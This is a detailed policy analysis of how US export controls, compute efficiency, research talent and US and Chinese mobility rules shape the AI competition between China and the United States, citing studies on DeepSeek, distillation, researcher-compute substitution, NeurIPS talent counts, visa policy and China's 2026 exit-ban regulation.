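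An efficient method also helps rivals with more chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of capability, from a performance effect, which lets every developer get a better model from its existing budget. If a new method halves the compute needed for any result, a developer with 100,000 chips can do what used to take 200,000, and one with 10,000 can do what used to take 20,000. The smaller developer can build models it couldn't before, but the larger one still has ten times as much effective compute.

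DeepSeek strengthened this objection by publishing its methods, which American developers can use on more and better chips. Chinese developers in general have kept relatively few of their methods secret. There is also little reason to think that such ideas come only from a shortage. Researchers at Google developed mixture-of-experts language models in 2017, and every developer benefits from cheaper models.

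Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether developers with little computing power might think of better methods. They have good researchers, and they can take risks on small runs that would be too expensive on large ones. But testing a method takes computing power, and American companies pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for price differences. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of computing power, produced many of the most important advances, including reasoning models.

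### Methods that pay off only at scale

Some methods may even widen the gap, because they save a larger share of the compute in large training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested raised training efficiency less than tenfold.

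Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding one. They extrapolated these results to the size of real models and estimated that the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that algorithmic progress has most helped developers with more computing power.

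The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so applying the results to models with hundreds of billions is a large extrapolation. Improvements to the Transformer since 2017 also seemed to help equally at every size tested. If DeepSeek's innovations are of that kind, they do not change the ratio between rich and poor developers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and uses a simple model to show what it could mean. Capability is C, the quality of algorithms is A, and training compute is T:

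C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose one developer has a T of 1, another has a T of 10, and A rises from 5 to 10. The first developer's capability stays at 1 because it lacks the compute to use the better algorithms, while the second developer's doubles from 50 to 100. This example is deliberately extreme, since Chinese developers clearly do gain from new methods.

The same work suggests another explanation, which partly supports the backfire argument. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they were working on ever larger models. If so, researchers who can't scale up might find methods that suit small budgets, and those would help China more than the United States. Chinese developers have not yet shown that such methods exist, and the methods they have published seem to work well for everyone.

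There is good evidence that Chinese developers became very efficient, and some evidence that the chip shortage encouraged this. But the controls backfired only if the shortage led to better Chinese models than plentiful chips would have. The developers don't believe it did, since they keep trying to get more chips.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Measuring the effect properly would require knowing how the same Chinese companies and researchers would have done without export controls. Other countries are a poor substitute for that comparison. France's Mistral can buy any Nvidia chip it can afford, yet its Medium 3 model scored 135 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, below the 139 of a Qwen3 model from the previous month. This shows that unrestricted access to chips is not enough to reach the frontier, but not what Alibaba, which develops Qwen, would have done with more of them.

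Chinese AI companies are short of chips partly because they have less money than their American rivals. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies together bring in about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Even without export controls, they could not have bought as many chips as the American leaders, although Alibaba and other large companies could probably have afforded far more than they were allowed to buy.

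Chinese companies also bought chips before each restriction took effect. High-Flyer, the investment fund that created DeepSeek, had about 10,000 A100s before the first controls of October 2022. DeepSeek then trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell until October 2023. The model came out 14 months after those sales stopped, so its success is weak evidence of how well the stricter rule works. Chips last for years, and developers need time to install them and to train and release models, so a restriction may take two years or more to affect the capability gap.

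Distillation hides part of the effect too. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI. Compute for training frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. If nothing but compute mattered, a developer with a tenth of the leader's would be behind by:

ln(10) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 1.4 years, or about 17 months

The measured gap is less than half the expected one. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, can cut the compute needed several-fold. If it makes training three times as efficient, the expected lag falls to about nine months, and if five times, to about five months. This calculation is rough because it treats all compute spending as training spending. Still, distillation could explain most of the difference between the expected and measured gaps, and copying published methods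 could explain some of it.

The rental rule could provide a better test. If Chinese companies lose their overseas chips in February 2027 but keep the same staff, and their models then fall further behind, that would be strong evidence that chips are the bottleneck. But American developers are making distillation harder at the same time, so if Kimi K4 is late or disappointing, outsiders will struggle to tell which change was responsible.

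### The best model and the number of users

The shortage probably limits how many people Chinese companies can serve more than it limits how good their best model is. A training run needs a fixed amount of computing power, and a company can set chips aside for it, but the computing power needed for inference grows with every customer.

Training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about as much arithmetic as processing 44 trillion tokens in use, because each token takes about three times as much arithmetic in training. If 10 million people each used 50,000 tokens a day, their use would require that much arithmetic about every three months. The load on the chips would be heavier than this comparison implies, because chips run less efficiently when generating answers than when training.

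Moonshot ran into this problem within days of releasing Kimi K3. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported on 20 July 2026 that the company had stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing power. It had trained one of the best models in the world but could not sell it to everyone who wanted it. American companies have also limited popular products at busy times, so the pause alone doesn't prove that export controls were the cause, but Moonshot had fewer ways than those companies to get more chips quickly.

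Efficient models make the chip shortage less of a problem. CAISI compared the cost of using DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, at their developers' prices. Across seven benchmarks, DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, and it was cheaper on five. Publishing the weights also lets other companies run a Chinese model on their own chips, though its developer may then earn nothing from those users.

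For this reason, the shortage may limit Chinese AI companies' sales more than it limits the use of AI in China. Zheng reports that Triolo thinks Chinese businesses may be adopting AI faster than American ones, and most of their tasks don't need the best model available. The developers are in a harder position because they need chips to earn the revenue that pays for more chips. As Lin said of Alibaba, researchers can't use the chips that are serving customers to develop the next model.

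## How much researchers matter, and where they train and work

When a laboratory has few chips, good researchers can make up for some of the shortage by choosing experiments carefully. China seems well placed to benefit because it trains more of the world's leading AI researchers than any other country, and a growing share of them stay to work there. But economists can't yet say how far researchers can replace chips, and most counts of leading researchers cover conference authors rather than the staff of the few companies that build frontier models.

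### What researchers know that papers leave out

A paper describes the method that worked. The researchers behind it also remember which methods failed and what the early signs of failure were. That helps them judge which experiment to run next, a skill known as research taste.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of this skill in chip time. If an expert needs 20 hours on a chip to reach a result and someone else needs 10, the second person has twice the expert's taste. In that sense, better judgement reduces the need for chips. But someone with twice the taste may not do as well with half as many chips, because the advantage depends partly on learning from each experiment before designing the next.

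Skill in running experiments also saves compute. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which draws on interviews with researchers at leading AI companies, lists designing better experiments and removing subtle bugs among the possible gains. An unnoticed bug wastes chip time and can lead a laboratory to drop a good idea.

Experience also matters in large training runs, which can go wrong in ways that small ones don't. During DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training, for example, the model's error kept spiking.

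Companies also keep some methods secret. Developers know from published research how to divide compute between a larger model and more data in the main training run. The equivalent rules for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A laboratory that doesn't know these rules has to find them through its own experiments or hire someone who already knows roughly what they are.

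### Why a few hundred people can matter more than a headcount

Digital Science, a research data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article. Despite this much larger headcount, China is not far ahead in AI.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to work on frontier models. A company needs only a few hundred of them. DeepSeek's seven main papers have 356 authors in total, 31 of whom are listed on all seven.

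Such small groups can be enough partly because chips limit how many ideas a laboratory can test. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a laboratory short of compute would gain nothing from an AI researcher whose ideas were no better than those of its best human researcher. The same reasoning applies to human researchers. If a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month and its staff propose 1,000, a new researcher helps only by proposing something better than the 100 it would have run anyway, or by choosing among them better. This becomes harder the fewer chips the laboratory has. A large national pool of researchers still helps because it gives companies more people to choose the best from.

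### How far people can replace chips

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the research effort that a laboratory gets from its research compute K and research labour L, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising laboratory will use about σ% more compute per researcher.

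When σ is above one, compute and researchers are substitutes, and enough good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. When σ is below one, they are complements, and each additional researcher helps less as the laboratory's output approaches a ceiling set by its compute. When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which has no ceiling.

The table applies the formula to a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's research compute, giving the two inputs equal weight.

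| σ | Researchers needed to match the rival |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 10 times as many |
| 0.83 | about 81 times as many |
| 0.5 | impossible: unlimited researchers reach only 20% of the rival's effort |
| 0 | impossible: the laboratory stays at 10% |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 yearly observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in that decade, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, the most favorable estimate in the table for a country short of chips.

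They also tried a second version that replaces K with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. They reasoned that experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

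Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly records of research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The second version therefore treats the number of large experiments as constant, which makes it a poor basis for estimating the effect of running more of them. The first is sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell from above one to 0.89.

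Newer work hasn't settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, to which Whitfill and Wu both contributed, calls their findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies randomly vary research teams' staff and compute and compare the results. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity below one without estimating it, and applies it to tasks within research rather than to people and chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a formula equivalent to a σ of 0.83. With that value, unlimited superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold.

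Under the second version, a Chinese laboratory with a tenth of its rival's research compute can run as many experiments as its rival, each near the size of the laboratory's own largest models, if those models also take a tenth of the training compute. The shortage then does little harm to research on models of that size, but it becomes a serious problem when the laboratory tries to train models as large as its rival's.

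In a company that minimises costs, each input's share of spending also indicates how much a little more of it would add to research effort. If staff take about a third of the research budget and compute most of the rest, 10% more researchers would add about 3%, and 10% more compute about 6%. This assumes the company can buy as much of each as it wants at the going price. Chinese companies can't do that with chips, so an extra chip is probably worth more to them than chips' share of their spending suggests.

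### Ideas that need few chips

Many useful ideas have come from small experiments. Scher cites a study that found researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP. That is about a ten-thousandth of the compute in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run, so a good university group could afford it.

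But a laboratory doesn't know in advance which small results will hold up. Scher also reports that people in the industry say many ideas that do well in small experiments disappoint in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important methods show their full value only at scale. A talented team with few chips can therefore find promising ideas, but may have to wait for someone with more chips to show which of them matter.

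### When AI does part of the research

AI systems now do some of the work that researchers used to do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes OpenAI saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Technical workers in one survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model includes a figure of about four times. These are people's own estimates, so the upward trend is more informative than the exact numbers.

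AI models can also choose experiments well. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with recent experience at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind to design experiments on eight research problems. Each attempt could use one H100 for at most 40 hours. Twenty AI models tackled the same problems, and a separate model wrote the code for everyone, so that only judgement would differ. The best performer, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was on average 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

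Since December 2025, the compute efficiency of the leading models on these tests has doubled about every three months. Their final results relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, so models have become much quicker at matching experts but have pulled ahead of them more slowly. The problems were also easy to check and gave quick feedback, which is rarely true of decisions about training runs on thousands of chips. Two of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that AI can easily produce many ideas but has more trouble telling good ones from bad.

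Whitfill and Wu's model shows what this change could do to the value of human talent. Once an AI system can do a researcher's job, research labour becomes:

L = human researchers + (algorithm quality × inference compute) ÷ compute needed per AI researcher

The second term depends on chips. A laboratory with few chips can run fewer experiments and has fewer AI systems to design them, so a large human workforce gives it less of an advantage than before. But good judgement from AI doesn't take many chips, and it could help such a laboratory get more out of each experiment.

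Much depends on which models the laboratory can use. If compute efficiency keeps doubling every three months, a laboratory using models six months behind the frontier would have automated researchers a quarter as efficient with compute as the leader's. The few people who can judge expensive, uncertain bets would remain valuable in either country.

### Where leading researchers come from and work

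Most studies of AI talent count researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the field's most selective conferences. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, compared the 2019 and 2022 conferences. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Ma and Yang, September 2026) extended the count to 2025. For where researchers worked in 2019 and 2022, the table also draws on *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025).

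| Conference | Authors studied | First degree from China | Working in the US | Working in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 675 | 29% | 59% | 11% |
| 2022 | 867 | 47% | 42% | 28% |
| 2025 | 10,280 | nearly 60% | 34% | 41% |

The 2022 figures are rough. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a 7% margin of error for its random sample of 186 papers. Ma and Yang's own figure for people working in the United States in 2022 is 46.4%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Still, China's rise from 11% to 41% is far too large to be sampling error.

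The American share of researchers can fall while the number of researchers in America grows. NeurIPS accepted nearly twice as many papers in 2022 as in 2019, so the United States had more authors at the conference despite its smaller share.

China's share has grown partly because more of its graduates stay. 凤凰网 reports that 69% of authors with a first degree from China were working there in 2025, up from 57% in 2022. Ma told reporters that China's AI industry, with companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, now attracts researchers while other pressures push them away from the United States, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Peking and Tsinghua universities now lead the ranking of institutions where leading researchers work, while ETH Zurich and Oxford have dropped out of the top group, according to Stan's *China overtakes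 the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026).

### Who stayed in America

Sheehan and Zhuang also traced people from the 2019 sample to check whether Chinese researchers were leaving the United States in large numbers, and found that most had stayed. Of the 100 who had a Chinese first degree and were studying or working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, ten had left for Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. *Voices of Innovation*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also found that 87% of leading foreign-born or foreign-educated AI researchers in America were still at institutions there in September 2022.

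Most established Chinese researchers in the United States stayed, while a growing share of younger ones never left China. The American shortfall will appear slowly, as older researchers retire or move away and fewer people arrive to replace them.

A few departures can still matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who left for China, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. In 2026, the company's Kimi K3 was one of the closest Chinese rivals to the leading American models. Counts of researchers don't reflect this kind of influence, since Yang and a doctoral student with one accepted paper each count as one person.

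### What the counts miss

Counts of NeurIPS authors are a poor proxy for the staff of frontier laboratories. Companies that keep their methods secret have little reason to publish at the conference, and many of the engineers who keep large training runs going never write papers. Many authors are still students, and the conference leans towards theory. The Chinese commentary *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* (虎嗅网, 2026) warns against treating such counts as a measure of national strength, because they leave out chips, capital and the ability to turn research into products.

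*China is winning the AI talent race*, an article in The Economist, found that roughly 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree. Another analysis by the magazine, reported by 凤凰网, found that only 15% of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had any degree from a Chinese university. At Meta, by contrast, a leaked list suggested that half of the first members of its Superintelligence Labs came from China.

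The counts also use the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for origin. Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan but earned a first degree at Princeton, so this method would count Li as American. It would also count a foreign student who graduated in Beijing as Chinese. Results depend on the method even for the same conference. The Economist found that 51% of researchers at NeurIPS 2025 had started out in China, several points below Ma and Yang's figure.

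### Who built DeepSeek's models

Studying one company's researchers avoids part of this problem. In 2025, Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* traced the careers of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Only 24% had ties to the United States, and most of those had spent just one year there. The Hoover Institution published an update by Johnston and Zegart in June 2026, with two more papers and 356 authors.

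Johnston and Zegart could establish the careers of 271 of those authors, and 145 of them (53.5%) had only ever held positions at Chinese institutions. The share among all 356 authors is between 41% and 65%, depending on the histories of the other 85. Even at 41%, China can train a large part of a frontier team without sending anyone abroad.

Of the core team of 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten have had purely Chinese careers. The 80 authors who had held an American affiliation were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them now work in China.

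The update also reports that how long researchers stayed in the United States did not predict whether they returned. That result can't be generalised, because people who stayed to work for American companies would rarely appear on a DeepSeek paper. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, which included such people, the great majority stayed.

These careers give some support to Li Qiang's complaint about restrictions on exchange. DeepSeek could recruit most of its staff from people trained in China, but time abroad seems to have been more common among the people most central to its work.

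## American and Chinese limits on where researchers may go

Both governments now restrict the kind of travel that was common among DeepSeek's core team. The United States limits who may come to study or work and which technology foreign employees may see, while China limits who may leave. Most of the American rules are public and several years old, so economists have had time to study their effects. China's strictest limits date from 2026, and outsiders know some of them only through anonymous sources.

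### Who may study in the United States

Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, bars some Chinese citizens from entering the United States on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research. It applies to people who receive money from a Chinese organisation that supports "military-civil fusion", or who have ever studied at, worked for or done research for one. The proclamation defines military-civil fusion as acquiring foreign technology and diverting it to China's armed forces. Undergraduates, permanent residents and people in fields that would not aid military-civil fusion are exempt. President Biden left the proclamation in place, and it has no end date.

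The State Department has not published the list of organisations, so applicants can't be sure whether the ban covers them. Universities infer from refusals that the list includes the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven Chinese universities with close ties to the arms industry. CSET's *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021) estimated that the ban would keep out 3,000 to 5,000 (16–26%) of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start American graduate degrees in science and engineering each year. The State Department refused about 2,000 applications on this ground in the 2021 fiscal year. That count excludes people who didn't apply because they expected a refusal.

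Consular officers can also refuse anyone they believe is coming to evade export controls. Applicants in sensitive fields go through an extra security check that can take months. In 2018 the State Department cut the visas of some Chinese graduate students, including those in robotics, from five years to one. Students whose visas have expired can stay and finish their degrees, but they need a new visa to return if they visit home.

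In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Two weeks later, Trump said Chinese students were welcome, as part of a trade deal over rare earths. The administration was bargaining with student visas, as it soon would with the H20 chip. A student choosing a five-year doctoral programme has to consider that the policy could change again.

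The Institute of International Education counted about 373,000 Chinese students in the United States in 2019–20 and 266,000 in 2024–25. The pandemic, rising costs and better universities in China contributed to the decline, so the decline alone is weak evidence of the effect of visa policy.

### The H-1B visa and its $100,000 fee

Most foreign graduates who stay to work for an American company need an H-1B visa. The government issues 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to PTI's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). Demand usually exceeds these limits, and a lottery then decides who may apply. Indian citizens receive about 70% of approvals and Chinese citizens about 12%.

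In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. The government justified it mainly by saying that employers were using the visas to replace Americans with cheaper workers. The fee didn't apply to students already in the country who switched to a work visa. A laboratory could therefore hire a new Chinese PhD from Stanford without paying the fee, but would have to pay it to bring an equally good one from Tsinghua.

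On 8 June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for 20 states that had challenged the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). He found that the fee violated the separation of powers and the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how agencies make rules (Thyagarajan, *Here is why US Court struck down President Donald Trump’s $100,000 H-1B*). On 24 July, an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026).

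The administration then tried two other routes. The Department of Homeland Security proposed a slightly higher fee of $103,265 through ordinary rulemaking and took public comments until 24 September, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). That procedure may answer the objection under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the department would still have to show that Congress lets it charge so much. The administration also renewed the blocked fee and added other limits on hiring skilled foreigners, according to Anderson's *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (2026).

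A company that spends billions on chips can afford the $100,000 fee for a researcher it badly wants. The fee would be a much bigger obstacle for a start-up, or for a university that pays a postdoctoral researcher about $65,000 a year. A rule the department issued in December 2025 also helps well-paid AI engineers. It gives four lottery entries to applicants at the highest of four wage levels and one entry to those at the lowest. The department estimated that applicants at the highest level would have a 61% chance of selection, compared with 15% at the lowest.

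### What foreign employees may see

Under the deemed-export rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Documents, conversations and close inspection of equipment can all count as sharing. If sending the technology to China would require a licence, an employer needs one before sharing it with a Chinese employee. Employers must say on an H-1B petition whether they need such a licence.

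The rule has a limited effect on AI laboratories. It doesn't cover published information, or basic research that a university intends to publish. A Chinese engineer can train a model on H100s in California because using a chip doesn't reveal how to make one. Companies that design chips or chipmaking machines are more exposed, but BIS left deemed exports out of the licence requirements it wrote for advanced AI chips in 2022.

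The control list has mostly not covered unpublished training methods, which could matter most to a rival laboratory. An American company could generally teach them to a Chinese employee without a licence, so the company's own secrecy rules were the main protection. In June 2026 the American government went further in one case, with an order that also barred a laboratory's foreign staff from accessing its models.

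Permanent residents are exempt from the deemed-export rule. But Chinese applicants often wait several years for employment-based green cards, because citizens of any one country can generally receive no more than 7% of those issued each year.

### The security case and the China Initiative

Some Chinese researchers have stolen AI technology from American companies. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding took more than two thousand pages about the chips and software that Google uses for AI while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so researchers who don't want to spy could come under pressure to do it.

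A separate concern is that foreign universities may train people who go on to work for the Chinese military. *Picking Flowers, Making Honey* (Joske, 2018), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that the Chinese military had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to foreign universities since 2007, and that some of them hid who employed them. The institute's *China Defence Universities Tracker* (2019) found that nearly 30% of Seven Sons graduates who got jobs went into the defence sector.

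That figure is a good reason to look closely at applicants from these universities, but a ban on whole institutions also excludes many people who would not have gone into defence work. If the proclamation keeps out 4,000 people a year and 30% of them would have gone into such work, it blocks those 1,200 and 2,800 others. The real share is probably below 30%, because students who apply to American universities are less likely than their classmates to want a career in Chinese defence.

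Visa screening also wouldn't have stopped Ding, who began copying files about three years after joining Google. Companies can reduce that risk by limiting access to valuable files and watching for unusual copying, regardless of an employee's nationality. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, took a similar view of universities in *Fundamental Research Security* (2019). It found that foreign influence was a real problem, but recommended stricter disclosure of funding and outside jobs and warned against shutting out foreign researchers.

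The Justice Department ran its China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to find and prosecute economic espionage. Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021) built a database of 77 cases and about 150 defendants for their MIT Technology Review article, *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted about a quarter. The conviction rate was low partly because many defendants were in China, where the United States could not arrest them.

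Over time, prosecutors brought more cases against academics for failing to disclose Chinese jobs or grants, without accusing them of passing on secrets. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about payments from a Chinese university. But prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest. When the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, it said it had found no bias in the prosecutions but that grouping them under that name had created a harmful perception of bias.

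### What the American measures did to research

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers, 42% were afraid to do research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% intended to avoid applying for more. Worried people may have been more likely to answer the survey, and many of those who had thought about leaving may not leave.

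The same team also traced scientists' actual moves through the affiliations listed on their papers. Nearly 20,000 scientists of Chinese descent who started their careers in the United States left between 2010 and 2021. Departures rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, and two thirds of those who left went to China. China was also spending more on science in those years, so the Initiative can't explain the whole increase.

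Other studies use comparison groups to separate the effect of American policy from such trends. In *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, Jia, Roberts, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied more than 113,000 scientists, mostly in the life sciences, comparing Americans who had worked with Chinese partners with those who had worked with partners elsewhere. After the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018, the first group became less productive relative to the second, especially when influential papers counted for more.

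*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin, Paluskiewicz and colleagues, 2023) does the reverse, comparing researchers in China who had American co-authors before the Initiative with those who had European ones. Afterwards, the group with American co-authors worked with them less, and the average quality of its papers and co-authors fell. The most productive researchers lost the most, as did those in fields that Americans led. This is some of the best evidence for Li Qiang's complaint, because it shows that losing contact with Americans harmed Chinese research.

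The effect on Chinese science as a whole seems to be smaller. In *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Flynn, Glennon, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues found that researchers in China cited American work much less as tensions rose, but their average output did not fall. Scientists of Chinese descent in the United States became 2–6% less productive. Between 2016 and 2019, graduate students of Chinese descent became 16% less likely to choose an American doctoral programme, and those who came became 4% less likely to stay afterwards.

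The Chinese students who turned away from the United States mostly went to other English-speaking countries rather than staying in or returning to China. So restrictions that put off Chinese students may send them to Britain, Canada or Australia rather than to Chinese laboratories. Established scientists seem to behave differently, since most of those who left the United States went to China.

Employers can also move jobs abroad when they can't get visas for foreign workers. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024), Glennon combined H-1B records with confidential government data on the foreign offices of American multinationals. The annual limit on H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, which hurt companies that relied heavily on the visas more than others. In 2007 and 2008 the government rejected applications by lottery, so some companies lost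 more workers than others by chance. Companies that lost more visas hired more people abroad, particularly in China, India and Canada. They added about 0.4 jobs abroad for each rejected visa, or 0.9 at the most international companies.

By that estimate, a thousand visa rejections would move 400 to 900 jobs out of the United States. Glennon's data predate modern AI, and American frontier laboratories would probably expand in London or Toronto before Beijing. But large technology companies have long run research centres in China, and engineers trained there can later join a Chinese competitor without needing a visa.

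None of these studies covers frontier AI laboratories alone. AI researchers depend less than biologists on shared equipment or federal grants, and they can read about most new methods online. The results are therefore better evidence of how restrictions change where people go than of how much they slow AI.

### The exit rules that China has published

On 31 July 2026, China's State Council, its cabinet, published a regulation on leaving and entering the country, and it took effect on 15 September. Article 4 lists three kinds of conduct that can lead to an exit ban. They are set out below from the official text in Xinhua's *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026).

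| Conduct by a Chinese citizen | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Border offences, such as obtaining travel documents by fraud, that led to police detention | Immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years |
| Illegal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A national ministry or a provincial government | 6 months to 3 years after returning |
| Breaking export control, technology transfer or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another national ministry | No limit stated |

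The third ground is the one that concerns AI researchers. China has its own list of technologies that companies need permission to export, and in 2020 it added some AI technologies, including those for recommending content. Someone who took such technology to a foreign employer could therefore break the rules and face an exit ban of any length.

Chinese officials say critics exaggerate the rule's reach. The immigration agency told Global Times that the rule would not affect ordinary tourism, study or business (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities*, 2026). An unnamed police university professor told the newspaper that a ban requires both a violation and a possible danger to security, so normal academic exchanges are safe. The professor also pointed out that the United States can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad are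 likely to seriously damage national security.

The wording supports the professor's view that a ban requires a violation. But in Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the article refers to "export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations", so the list of rules is open-ended. A ministry can impose the ban without a court first finding a violation. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP, in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". Chong added that outsiders will learn how broadly China uses the power only from actual cases.

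There may be few public cases. Article 6 requires authorities to give the person written reasons for the ban and explain how to challenge it, but they may skip this if telling the person could affect national security. That exception could easily apply to a researcher accused of endangering technological security, who might first hear of the ban at the airport. Under Article 3, border officers can also ask for documents and electronic data to check why someone is travelling, and stop anyone who gives a false reason, such as an engineer who claims to be going on holiday but is travelling to a job interview.

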